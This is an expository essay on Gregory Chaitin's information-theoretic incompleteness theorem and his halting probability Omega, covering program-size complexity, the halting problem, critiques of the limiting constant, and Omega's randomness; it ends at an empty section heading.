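# Gregory Chaitin's halting probability Omega and his information-theoretic incompleteness theorem

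## Background: program length, halting and formal systems

Gregory Chaitin, born in 1947, is an Argentine-American mathematician and computer scientist who helped found algorithmic information theory, the study of the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. His best-known results concern the limits of mathematical proof. He showed that every consistent formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that never leads to a contradiction, has a finite limit such that the system cannot prove that any particular string of digits needs a program longer than that limit. He also defined a number, Omega, as the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops, and showed that no program can substantially compress its binary digits.

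Mathematicians do not dispute these theorems. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof of the limit on formal systems, which the AI model Claude wrote under Coquand's supervision. The disagreement is about what the theorems mean. Chaitin (2006) concluded in *Scientific American* that there can never be a "theory of everything" for all of mathematics, and elsewhere he has held that some mathematical facts are true for no reason. Critics doubt that theorems about program length support such broad conclusions. Weighing their objections requires some older ideas, starting with program length.

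### The shortest program for a string

The string "01" repeated a million times is two million bits long, but a tiny program can print it. The program needs only a loop that prints "01" and the number one million, which takes 20 bits in binary. A record of a million fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is half as long as the repeating string, but it almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the entire record and copies it out, which is about a million bits long.

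A fair coin produces every string of a given length with the same probability, so ordinary probability does not distinguish a perfectly regular string from a messy one. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) explains that the two kinds of string can be distinguished only by asking what computation could have produced them.

The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. (Chaitin usually writes H(x).) No string has a complexity much above its own length, because a program can always include the string as a table and print it. *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* (Chaitin 1974) gives the length of such a program, for a string of n bits, as n bits plus a fixed number for the printing instructions. In the mid-1970s Chaitin and Leonid Levin introduced a version of K that counts only self-delimiting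 programs, which mark their own end. This raises K by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the string's length.

The definition does not depend on running time. A 500-bit program that takes a billion years to print x counts the same as a 500-bit program that finishes at once. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English reprint of a 1965 paper, regarded this as an important disadvantage, since some objects with very short programs might take an unrealistically long time to reconstruct.

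Three people arrived at program-size complexity independently, for different purposes. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher, wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning. Vitanyi (2010), in *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory*, dates Solomonoff's first report on the subject to November 1960. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the programs that produce them. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov wanted to measure how much information a single object contains. He doubted that anyone could sensibly place *War and Peace* in a set of "possible novels" with a probability for each. Chaitin, then an undergraduate at the City College of New York, wanted to define randomness, and his first paper on the subject appeared in 1966.

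Kolmogorov later wrote that he had reached similar conclusions in 1963 and 1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's work. The concept is still called "Kolmogorov complexity". According to Vitanyi, Solomonoff's papers received little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968.

### The choice of machine

Every program is written for a particular computer, so K(x) depends on the computer chosen. The usual choice is a universal machine, which can run any program written for any other computer once a fixed translation prefix is added to the program. Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936.

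Chaitin constructs a universal machine U by numbering all possible computers. U reads i zeros followed by a 1, then treats the rest of its input as computer number i would. If computer number i has an m-bit program for some string, U has a program of m + i + 1 bits for the same string. The extra i + 1 bits do not depend on the string. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares this construction to a self-extracting archive, where the sender attaches the decompression program to the compressed file in case the recipient does not have it.

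If the other computer, V, is also universal, the same reasoning runs in the opposite direction. The two complexities of a string therefore never differ by more than a constant c:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

This is the invariance theorem, which *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin separately. The theorem requires the translation prefix to have a fixed length. Bédard describes a machine that can imitate every other machine but accepts the imitated program only as a long row of ones. This encoding lengthens programs by far more than a constant, so the theorem does not cover that machine.

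One can think of c as the length of a compiler from one programming language to another. Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable choices of machine would give answers within hundreds of bits of each other, not tens of thousands, and that the complexity of *War and Peace* was therefore effectively unique. His estimate depends on limiting the choice to reasonable machines, because the theorem itself sets no upper limit on c. In *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008), Delahaye and Zenil point out that changing the machine can even reverse a comparison. If one string is simpler than another on a given machine, one can build a second universal machine that reverses the order by assigning the more complex string a very short program.

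For short strings, the constant can outweigh everything else, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) stresses. Calling a particular 20-bit string complex means very little unless one names the machine. The constant matters less as strings get longer, and a claim such as "almost all strings of length n have complexity close to n" holds on every universal machine. However, any exact number of bits in Chaitin's theorems depends on the choice of machine.

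### Most strings have no short program

The claim about almost all strings follows from counting. There is one program of length zero, there are two of length one, four of length two, and so on. The number of programs shorter than n − k bits is therefore at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1.

There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, and each outputs at most one string. Since there are 2^n strings of length n, the share of them that can be compressed by more than k bits is less than 2^(n−k)/2^n, or 1/2^k.

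With k = 10, that is fewer than one string in 1,024, so a million coin tosses have a better than 99.9% chance of producing a string whose complexity is at least 999,990. With k = 20, it is fewer than one in a million. With k = 0, the count shows that every length has at least one string with no program shorter than the string.

The true share of compressible strings is even smaller because, as Bédard notes, many short programs never stop, others print strings of a different length, and several may print the same string. The argument also holds for every machine. A designer can give a few chosen strings very short programs, but there are too few short programs for most strings to have one.

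Kolmogorov and Chaitin each proposed to call a string random when its complexity is approximately equal to its length. Long random strings have the statistical properties expected of coin tosses, such as nearly equal numbers of zeros and ones. The counting argument shows that almost all long strings are random in this sense, but it does not identify any of them. Proving that a given string is random requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those may run for a very long time without any sign of whether they will halt.

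### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any given program and input, whether the program ever stops. The task is easy with a time limit. As Chaitin remarks in his lecture *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, one can find out whether a program halts within a year by running it for a year. Without a limit, running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that is still running might stop later.

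No program solves the halting problem in general. Suppose a program H did. We could then use H to build a program D that takes the text of any program p as input and runs H to determine whether p stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. Now suppose D is given its own text. If D stops, H outputs yes, so D loops forever. If D loops forever, H outputs no, so D stops. Both cases are contradictions, so H cannot exist.

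The undecidability of the halting problem is usually credited to Turing's 1936 paper, though some historians dispute this. Hamkins and Nenu (*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, 2024) trace the familiar self-referential argument to a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the term "halting problem" to Martin Davis.

### Why no program computes K

Bounding K from above is straightforward. If a 500-bit program prints x, then K(x) is at most 500. A systematic search runs every program up to the length of x plus a suitable constant, first for one step each, then for two, then for three, and so on, and records the length of the shortest program that has printed x so far. Shen shows that these estimates never rise and eventually reach K(x). But the search gives no sign of when they have reached it, because a shorter program that is still running may yet stop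 and print x.

Chaitin met this difficulty in practice in the early 1960s, in a programming course at Columbia University where students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. They might suspect that a 28-instruction program for printing the primes on an IBM 650 was the shortest possible, but according to Chaitin, they could never even begin to prove it.

No program can compute K(x) for every x, even in principle, as Bédard shows with a short proof. Suppose that some program M does. Write a second program that goes through all strings in order, uses M to find the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds some number B. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have B bits or fewer. The second program consists of M, some fixed instructions, and the number B, which takes about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits to write in self-delimiting form. Say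 that M and the instructions take 10,000 bits, and set B at 20,000. Writing B takes about 30 bits, so the whole program has about 10,030. But it prints a string whose complexity exceeds 20,000, which means that no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print it, and this is a contradiction. If M is larger, a larger B leads to the same contradiction, because B grows much faster than its logarithm. Therefore M cannot exist.

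Shen proves a stronger result. If a program gives only lower bounds on K, and these are always correct, then they never exceed some fixed ceiling, even if the program gives no answer for most strings.

### Formal systems

In the early twentieth century, the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed to make mathematical proof so exact that proofs could be checked mechanically. A formal system in this sense has a precise language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. Its theorems are the statements that follow from the axioms by the rules.

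Because proofs can be checked mechanically, a program can list every theorem. In Chaitin's description, the program generates all strings of one character in the system's language, then all strings of two characters, and so on. It tests whether each string is a valid proof and, if so, prints the theorem. The program never stops, but every theorem eventually appears. For many purposes, one can ignore the axioms and treat the formal system as this program, which has a length in bits.

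The standard examples are Peano arithmetic and ZFC, which is short for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Peano arithmetic deals with the whole numbers, and its axioms govern zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. ZFC is much stronger and is the closest thing in practice to a single formal system for all of mathematics. Both have infinitely many axioms, but a finite program can recognise them. Both can express claims about complexity, since "K(x) is greater than n" means that no program of n bits or fewer stops with x as its output.

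A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may prove false statements.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, establishes that every consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about the whole numbers unproved. Adding that statement as an axiom produces another formal system, which also has true statements it cannot prove. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, takes this to rule out a mathematical "theory of everything", the same phrase Chaitin used for the lesson of his own work. If Gödel's theorem already implies this, Chaitin's contribution must be to measure the incompleteness or explain it.

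The unsolvability of the halting problem shows why such gaps exist, at least in sound systems. Suppose a sound system could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. One could then decide whether any program p halts by running p while listing the system's theorems. Either p would halt, or the theorem "p never halts" would appear. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so some program runs forever without the system having a proof that it does.

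The same program p shows that a system can be consistent without being sound. Adding the false axiom "p stops" to Peano arithmetic makes the system unsound but leaves it consistent. Any contradiction in the enlarged system would amount to a proof, within Peano arithmetic, that p never stops, and there is no such proof.

A consistent system containing basic arithmetic never proves a false lower bound on K, even if the system is unsound. Suppose it proves "K(x) is greater than n" when this is false. Then some program of at most n bits prints x, and, as Coquand notes, the system can prove this by running the program and recording each step. The system would therefore contradict itself.

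## The theorem that a formal system cannot certify high complexity

A consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic proves only true lower bounds on K. Chaitin showed in 1971 that for each such system F there is a number L such that F does not prove "K(x) is greater than n" for any string x when n is L or more. Only finitely many strings have a complexity of L or less, so infinitely many true statements of this form have no proof in F.

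The limiting constant of F is the smallest number c for which F proves no statement of the form "K(x) is greater than c". Chaitin's proof gives an upper bound on this constant. The later dispute is about whether we can learn anything about F from it.

### The proof

Chaitin (1971) gave a two-page proof of the theorem in *Computational Complexity and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*. He measured complexity by the number of states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules, with one set of rules for each state. The same argument works when complexity is measured in bits.

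For any positive integer n, we can write a program that searches through all proofs in F, shortest first. If it finds a proof of "K(x) is greater than n" for any x, it prints x and stops. The number n takes ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits in binary, where the brackets mean rounding down. The rest of the program, including the axioms of F and the proof checker, takes c_F bits, which does not depend on n.

Now suppose that F does prove a statement of this form. The program then finds the first such proof and prints its x. The statement is true, so K(x) is greater than n. But the program has just printed x, so K(x) is no greater than the program's length. Therefore

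n < K(x) ≤ c_F + ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1.

This is impossible for large n, because n grows much faster than log n. For every such n, F contains no proof of the kind the program searches for, so the program runs forever.

Chaitin estimated that the system cannot certify complexity above about c_F + log₂ c_F. The newsletter's editor wrote in a footnote that he could not verify this and had reached 2c_F + 2 by "rather loose arguments". Either figure is enough for the theorem, though Chaitin's is tighter.

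The proof assumes that any lower bound proved in F is true. F need not be sound for this, only consistent, because proving a false lower bound would make F inconsistent. Chaitin mentions a similar theorem about the running time of infinite computations that needs a stronger assumption than consistency.

### Berry's paradox

Chaitin compared his proof to the Berry paradox, named after G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. The phrase "the least natural number not nameable in fewer than 10000000 characters" has fewer than a hundred characters, yet it seems to name that number.

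One way out is to object that "nameable" has no exact meaning. Complexity gives it one, since a program is an exact kind of name. The phrase then becomes "the first string whose complexity is greater than n", which does not translate into a short program because no program can compute K. Chaitin's proof instead uses, roughly, "the string with the first proof in F that its complexity is greater than n", which a short program can carry out because programs can check proofs. If this program printed anything, it would produce a contradiction, so it never prints anything.

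### An example in bits

Suppose that c_F is 10,000. The number 10,014 takes 14 bits in binary, so the search program for n = 10,014 is 10,014 bits long. If it printed a string, that string would have a program of 10,014 bits but require more than 10,014 bits, which is a contradiction. F therefore proves no statement "K(x) is greater than n" for any n of 10,014 or more. Writing n in self-delimiting form would raise this threshold by 13 bits.

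Most strings of 20,000 bits have a complexity far above 10,014. There are fewer than 2^10,015 programs of at most 10,014 bits and 2^20,000 strings, so the share of strings with a complexity of 10,014 or less is below 2^−9,985. If we toss a coin 20,000 times, the result almost certainly has a complexity above 10,014, but F cannot prove it. A system such as Peano arithmetic can prove the counting argument, and so can prove that nearly all strings of this length are complex, but it cannot prove this of any particular string.

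Shen roughly estimates that, for formal arithmetic or set theory, the constant is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of machine. If so, a million coin tosses would almost certainly produce a string whose complexity is above 100,000, but no proof of this would exist in either system.

### Ten pounds of axioms

The number c_F depends on both the axioms of F and the instructions for searching through proofs. Chaitin (1974) separated the two in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*. He treated a formal system as a program p that lists its theorems. If p is the shortest such program, its length |p| is the complexity of F.

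Consider a computer C whose input is k zeros, then a 1, then p. C runs p until it lists a theorem of the form "K(x) is greater than |p| + 2k + 1", then prints x. This input has |p| + k + 1 bits. A universal machine can imitate C if we add a translation prefix of some fixed length s, so it can print x from |p| + k + 1 + s bits. We are free to choose k, so let k equal s. The program then has |p| + 2s + 1 bits, but the theorem states that x needs more than that. So F has no such theorem, and

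limiting constant of F ≤ complexity of F + 2s + 1.

The term 2s + 1 depends on the universal machine but not on F, so proving that a particular string has complexity greater than n requires at least about n bits of axioms.

Chaitin also showed that about n bits are enough to determine every string of complexity up to n. For example, one axiom could state how many programs of at most n bits halt, a number that fits into n + 1 bits. One then runs all programs of that length or shorter until that many have stopped. The rest will never stop, so the outputs determine which strings have complexity up to n and the exact complexity of each. The proofs are enormously long, but they need no further axioms.

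Chaitin saw a broader principle in these results. In 1974 he wrote that, in some circumstances, axioms containing fewer than t bits of information cannot yield theorems containing t bits. In 1982 he wrote that he would like to be able to say that a "twenty-pound theorem" cannot come from "ten pounds of axioms". On this view, the complexity of a theory's axioms measures the theory's power, and the limiting constant reflects that power.

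### Objections to the limiting constant as a measure of strength

The logician Michiel van Lambalgen objected in 1989 that the mathematics does not support this interpretation. The limiting constant depends only on which statements "K(x) is greater than n" a theory proves, and a theory can become much stronger without proving any more of them. He pointed out that infinitely many theories of increasing strength between Peano arithmetic and set theory have the same limiting constant. Nobody knew whether set theory's constant was larger than Peano arithmetic's.

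*On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) shows why theories of different strength must sometimes have the same limiting constant. Peano arithmetic contains an infinite sequence of weaker theories, each allowing proof by induction for more complicated statements than the one before. Their limiting constants are whole numbers no greater than the constant of Peano arithmetic, so infinitely many of these theories must share a constant.

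In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Raatikainen (1998) argued that the constant in Chaitin's theorem is an artifact of how one encodes programs. He numbers all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and takes the complexity of x to be the smallest number of a program that prints x. He can then renumber the programs to give the constant almost any value.

To make the limiting constant zero, he assigns the number 0 to a program that searches for a proof in F that some x has complexity greater than zero, then prints that x. If F had such a proof, the program would print x, so x would have complexity zero, contradicting the proof. If F is ZFC, every sound theory of arithmetic that ZFC contains also has a limiting constant of zero under this numbering.

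To make the constant enormous, he assigns the number 1 to a program that prints the axioms of F, and the numbers 2 through n, for some huge n, to programs that obviously never print anything. Program n + 1 prints the string "1". Even elementary arithmetic can then prove that "1" has complexity greater than n, although the axioms of F have complexity 1. The same construction works when complexity is measured in bits, using a universal machine that ignores every program that does not begin with a million zeros. On this machine, it is trivial to prove that every string has a complexity of at least a million.

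These examples do not contradict Chaitin's inequality. The translation prefix on the last machine is over a million bits long, so the term 2s + 1 is huge too. Raatikainen concedes that his encodings are bizarre but denies that any one encoding is privileged.

Raatikainen's other objections do not require strange encodings. A weak theory can have longer axioms than a strong one. A long, irregular list of equations of the form n = n makes a very complex theory, but every equation on it follows from the single axiom that everything equals itself. He also gives the example of primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory in actual use that avoids any assumption of infinite sets. Its axioms appear to be more complex than those of ZFC, although ZFC is far stronger.

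A weak theory can also have a high limiting constant. In a simplified version of one of Raatikainen's examples, we take the highest lower bound "K(x) is greater than m" that ZFC proves and add it as an axiom to Robinson arithmetic, a very weak system without induction. The new system has the same limiting constant as ZFC but proves hardly any mathematics. If we instead add a true statement with a larger m, its constant is higher than ZFC's. The added axiom has to contain the string x, which contributes more than m bits of complexity, so this example is also consistent with Chaitin's inequality.

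I think Raatikainen is right about strength, while Chaitin is right about the bound.

On a fixed machine, the limiting constant of a theory F is at most the complexity of F plus a constant that is the same for every F. A high limiting constant therefore requires complex axioms, but the converse is false, and neither number measures how much mathematics a theory can prove. Chaitin's method does not generally give the exact limiting constant, and Raatikainen notes that a method that always did would solve the halting problem.

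### Small programs that ZFC cannot settle

Raatikainen traces the limiting constant to the first program, in order of size, that runs forever but that F cannot prove runs forever. To prove that K(x) exceeds the size of that program, F would have to prove that the program does not print x, and he argues that F cannot do this.

This argument needs a correction. If a program searches for a contradiction in F and prints 0 when it finds one, F cannot prove that the program runs forever, but it can prove that the program never prints anything except 0. The program therefore does not stop F from proving lower bounds on the complexity of other strings, and Raatikainen's program gives only a minimum for the limiting constant. The constant itself is the smallest size n such that, for every string x, F cannot prove that no program of size n or less prints x. This constant still depends on how the machine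 encodes programs, so his broader point holds.

Researchers have looked for the smallest Turing machine that runs forever, though ZFC cannot prove that it does. The usual method is to build a machine that searches through all ZFC proofs and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZFC cannot prove this, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

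Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit example, a machine with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record was down to 432 states by August 2025 and fell four times in October 2026, with the help of AI models. Vladimir Reshetnikov set the current record of 215 states on October 21, 2026, and formalised the result with Claude. These machines search for proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but ZF and ZFC can prove that exactly the same machines run forever.

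A machine with 215 states and two tape symbols has 430 rules. Each rule takes about 10 bits, so the whole table takes about 4,300 bits. Chaitin's search program would need to be longer, because it also has to recognise statements about K, but Shen's estimate of 100,000 bits looks higher than necessary.

The 215-state machine is also the smallest known example for Peano arithmetic, since Peano arithmetic cannot prove that set theory is consistent either. The smallest possible machines for the two theories may differ in size. Three earlier machines share a common design, which allows a closer comparison. The one for Peano arithmetic has 372 states, the one for ZF has 432, and one for ZFC with an additional axiom about very large infinite sets has 493. With this design, each enormous increase in the strength of the theory adds only about 60 states.

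### Whether any machine is privileged

Raatikainen's renumbering would matter less if mathematicians could agree on one natural machine. In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) examined whether a stricter definition could narrow the choice. A machine is optimal if its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. The stricter definition requires the machine to be universal, meaning that for each other machine it has a fixed prefix that translates that machine's programs.

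The stricter requirement does not exclude any complexity function, because for every optimal machine there is a universal machine that gives each string the same complexity as the optimal machine does. The proof uses the fact that, for a large enough d, no shortest program begins with d zeros. One can therefore reassign all programs that begin with d zeros to imitate other machines without changing any string's complexity.

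Another option is to pick a machine. Leonid Levin proposed one and thought it would differ from other natural choices by at most a few hundred bits. Chaitin built one on the programming language LISP, and John Tromp built one on combinatory logic, a very simple formal language in which a universal program takes only 425 bits. None has become a standard. Bauwens and colleagues estimate the difference between ordinary programming languages at 10,000 to 100,000 bits, judging by the size of early compilers. That is about as large as Shen's estimate of the entire limiting constant, so switching between ordinary languages could obscure any difference between two theories.

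### Weighing the theorems themselves

A theorem's text can be more complex than the axioms that prove it, so Chaitin's principle is false if his image of ten pounds of axioms is read more literally, as a comparison of the two texts. For example, Peano arithmetic proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every number n. If n is a random number a million bits long, the theorem has a complexity of about a million bits, because n can be read from it. The axioms are much simpler. More generally, every theory has theorems more complex than its axioms, because it has infinitely many theorems and only finitely many sentences have a complexity below any given number.

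Raatikainen identifies a confusion between a sentence's complexity and the complexity it asserts. The two quantities are different, even though "K(x) is greater than n" can be a short sentence about a very complex string only if the language has a short way to refer to that string. Chaitin had already recognised the problem in 1992 and restated the principle to cover only theorems asserting that a specific object is much more complex than the axioms. Salehi observes that the restated principle is just the incompleteness theorem.

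In 2005, Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, tried to rescue the general principle by changing the measure. They subtract the length of a sentence from its complexity:

δ(x) = K(x) − |x|.

The sentence n + 1 = 1 + n is no longer a counterexample, because its length grows with its complexity. Calude and Jürgensen proved that for every sound theory containing arithmetic there is a number N such that no theorem has a δ above N.

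However, this bound does not distinguish theorems from other sentences, since it also holds for false and unprovable ones. *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (Grenet, 2010) corrected some details of the proof and spelled out the step that supplies the bound. A program can print any grammatical sentence by copying it out, with a fixed marker at the end, so the complexity of a sentence exceeds its length by at most a constant.

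Salehi reaches a similar result by a different argument. For any sentence S, the sentence "if 0 = 1, then S" is provable in every theory of arithmetic, because a false assumption implies anything. Its δ is at most slightly lower than that of S. Salehi presents this as a counterexample to Calude and Jürgensen's theorem, but a counterexample would need an S whose δ is well above N, and Grenet's argument shows that no such sentence exists when N is the bound from the proof. Salehi's argument does show that for every sentence, some theorem has a δ at least nearly as high, so δ cannot explain why some sentences are unprovable.

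Other measures do satisfy the principle. Salehi lists all sentences in order and gives a theory the weight ½ if it proves the first, plus ¼ if it proves the second, plus ⅛ if it proves the third, and so on. A theory that proves everything another does weighs at least as much, and theories with different theorems have different weights. However, calculating a theory's weight requires knowing what it proves, so the weight cannot independently explain what the theory fails to prove.

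The limiting constant also satisfies the principle. If theory U has a larger limiting constant than theory T, then U proves some lower bound on complexity that T does not, so T cannot prove all the axioms of U. Comparing limiting constants on the same machine therefore gives information about the theories' relative strength when the constants differ, but not when they are equal.

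## Omega: definition, randomness and provable digits

The counting argument shows that almost every long string is complex, but it does not identify any of them, and a formal system cannot prove that a specific string's complexity exceeds the system's limiting constant. In 1975 Chaitin defined Omega, the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. The definition works only if each program's own bits determine where it ends. Omega's binary digits form a specific infinite sequence that no program can substantially compress.

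### Self-delimiting programs

The chance that coin tosses produce a particular program p is 2^−|p|, where |p| is the length of p in bits. If any string can serve as a program, adding up 2^−|p| for every program that halts does not give a probability, because the sum is infinite on a universal machine. Some computer halts on every input, and the universal machine can simulate it after reading a translation prefix. If this prefix has 10 bits, every string that begins with it halts. These strings make up 1/1,024 of all strings of each length from 10 bits upward, so each of these infinitely many lengths adds at least 1/1,024 to the sum.

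Self-delimiting programs avoid this problem. No program is the beginning of another, so the machine can read its program bit by bit without a separate signal that the program has ended. We can make any string self-delimiting by writing one zero for each of its bits, then a 1, then the string. For example, 101 becomes 0001101. The machine counts three zeros before the first 1, so it reads exactly three more bits after that 1.

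The sum is now finite because each program can be matched with an interval, and these intervals don't overlap. A program's interval contains the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. For the program 110, it runs from 0.110 to 0.111 and has length 1/8. Two intervals overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, so the intervals of self-delimiting programs never overlap, and their total length is at most 1. This result is Kraft's inequality. In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, Chaitin calls the self-delimiting condition "crucial", and he has said that it took him ten years to get the definition right. From here on, K counts only self-delimiting programs.

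### The halting probability

For a universal machine with self-delimiting programs, Omega is the sum

Ω = Σ 2^−|p|, taken over all programs p that halt.

A toy machine has only four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. Programs 0 and 110 halt, while 10 and 111 run forever. We toss a coin whenever the machine needs another bit. The first toss gives 0 with probability 1/2, and the first three tosses give 110 with probability 1/8. The machine halts in either case, so its halting probability is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, which is 0.101 in binary.

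The toy machine is not universal, and its halting probability is an ordinary fraction. A universal machine has infinitely many halting programs, so its Omega is an infinite sum.

The value of Omega depends on the machine. If we put a 0 in front of every program, Omega halves, and its binary digits move one place to the right. If we also let the one-bit program 1 halt, the new first digit becomes 1. Calude (2002) repeats these steps in *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness* to put any finite string in front of the digits of a given Omega. The opening digits therefore depend more on the design of the machine than on mathematics.

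### Whether Omega is a probability

Salehi, Manizheh Jalilvand and Behzad Nikzad argue that Omega is not the probability of choosing a halting program, because under any probability measure on finite strings that probability is less than Omega. Their proof assumes that all strings of the same length are equally likely. On the toy machine, whose halting programs are 0 and 110, this means that 0 has probability 1/2 only if every string chosen has one bit, which leaves no probability for 110. Together the two programs have probability at most 1/2, but Omega for this machine is 5/8.

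But in Chaitin's experiment nobody chooses the length beforehand, and the tossing continues for as long as the machine needs more bits. Barmpalias (2017), in *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, notes that the halting probability can be defined as a measure on infinite sequences of coin tosses. On the toy machine, half of all sequences begin with 0 and an eighth begin with 110, so 5/8 begin with a halting program. Salehi and his co-authors accept that Omega is a probability in this sense, which they describe as a probability about real numbers, not finite strings.

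Their theorem also covers less than its wording suggests, because it fails without the assumption about equal lengths. The coin tosses give the toy machine's programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and give every other finite string, such as 00, a probability of zero. These probabilities add up to 1, and those of the halting programs add up to 5/8. The objection is a good reason not to picture Omega as the chance of drawing a halting program from a bag of equally likely programs, but it does not affect any theorem about Omega.

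### What the first n digits determine

The first n digits of Omega determine which programs of up to n bits halt. If Ω_n is the number that these digits form, then Omega is less than Ω_n + 2^−n. We run all programs in parallel, starting new ones as we go, and add 2^−|p| to a running total whenever a program p halts. The total rises towards Omega, so it eventually reaches Ω_n. Any program of up to n bits that has not halted by then never will, because it would add at least 2^−n and the total would exceed Omega.

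On the toy machine, the first two digits are 0.10. The total reaches this value as soon as the program 0 halts. The program 10 never halts, because if it halted later, it would add 1/4 and bring the total to 0.11, which is more than 0.101.

There are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of up to n bits, including the empty one, so the first ten digits of Omega are enough to answer 2,047 questions about halting. Calude and Chaitin explain why so few digits suffice in *What Is . . . a Halting Probability?* (2010). The answers for N programs contain only about log₂ N bits of information, since knowing how many of the programs halt is enough to recover every answer.

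Some famous problems are questions about whether a program halts. Goldbach's conjecture, still open in April 2025, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first number that is not such a sum. The program could refute the conjecture but never confirm it. With enough digits of Omega, we could also confirm it, by waiting until the running total reached those digits and checking that the program had not halted. Bédard estimates that the first few thousand digits would be enough. The same method works for any statement that a single counterexample would refute, and it can also determine whether a given theory proves a statement, refutes it or does neither.

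The physicist Charles Bennett wrote in 1979 that Omega "embodies an enormous amount of wisdom in a very small space", but nobody could use this wisdom in practice, even if they knew the digits. The running total reaches Ω_n only after every program of up to n bits that ever halts has halted. If a computable function f(n) bounded this wait, we could solve the halting problem by running each program of n bits for f(n) steps. The waiting time therefore grows faster than any computable function, as Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002) point out in *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness*.

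### Why the digits have no short program

Because the digits of Omega settle so many cases of the halting problem, they cannot have a short program. Suppose we have the shortest program for the first n digits. We can extend it as follows:

1. Print the first n digits of Omega internally.
2. Use them to find every program of up to n bits that halts, and collect the outputs.
3. Output the first string that is not in this collection.

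No program of n bits or fewer outputs this string, so its complexity is greater than n. But the extended program does output it, and the extra instructions have some fixed length c. Therefore n < K(first n digits) + c, or

K(first n digits of Ω) > n − c for every n.

If the extra instructions take 1,000 bits, no program shorter than 999,000 bits prints the first million digits of Omega. An infinite sequence is algorithmically random if there is a constant c such that, for every n, no program shorter than n − c bits prints its first n digits.

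Therefore, no program computes Omega. A program that printed its digits in order could be given the number n and stop after the first n digits, and n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits to write. Omega is also irrational, since the digits of a fraction eventually repeat and are easy to compute. *Notes on random reals* (2012) derives both facts. Calude and Chaitin note that in every base, all digit blocks of the same length appear equally often in the long run, as one would expect from a random source.

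A real number chosen at random between 0 and 1 is algorithmically random with probability 1. Omega is unusual because it also has a short, exact definition. According to Barmpalias, the most concrete example before Chaitin's was a number that Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin described in 1970, and its definition was logically more complicated.

### Approaching Omega from below

The running total gives better and better lower bounds on Omega. Many calculations of π do the same, but for π we can also work out how large the remaining error is. No program can do this for Omega. If a program could determine when the total was within any chosen distance of Omega, we could compute Omega to any accuracy.

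Suppose the total has reached 0.0111 in binary. If one more four-bit program halts, the total becomes 0.1000 and all four digits change. A 0 in the total can become a 1 at any time, perhaps because a program halts after running for a billion years.

Omega's digits are algorithmically random, yet a program can approximate Omega from below. A real number between 0 and 1 has both properties if and only if it is an Omega number, the halting probability of some universal machine. Antonín Kučera and Theodore Slaman completed the proof in 2001, building on work by Robert Solovay and by Calude and his co-authors.

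Bauwens and colleagues outline how to construct a machine for any number ω with both properties. The hard step is to show that, for a given Omega number Ω,

ω = 2^−k Ω + α,

where k is a whole number and α is another number that a program can approach from below. The new machine imitates the old one on programs that begin with k zeros, which contributes 2^−k Ω to the halting probability. It uses programs with other beginnings to contribute α.

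### How many digits a theory can prove

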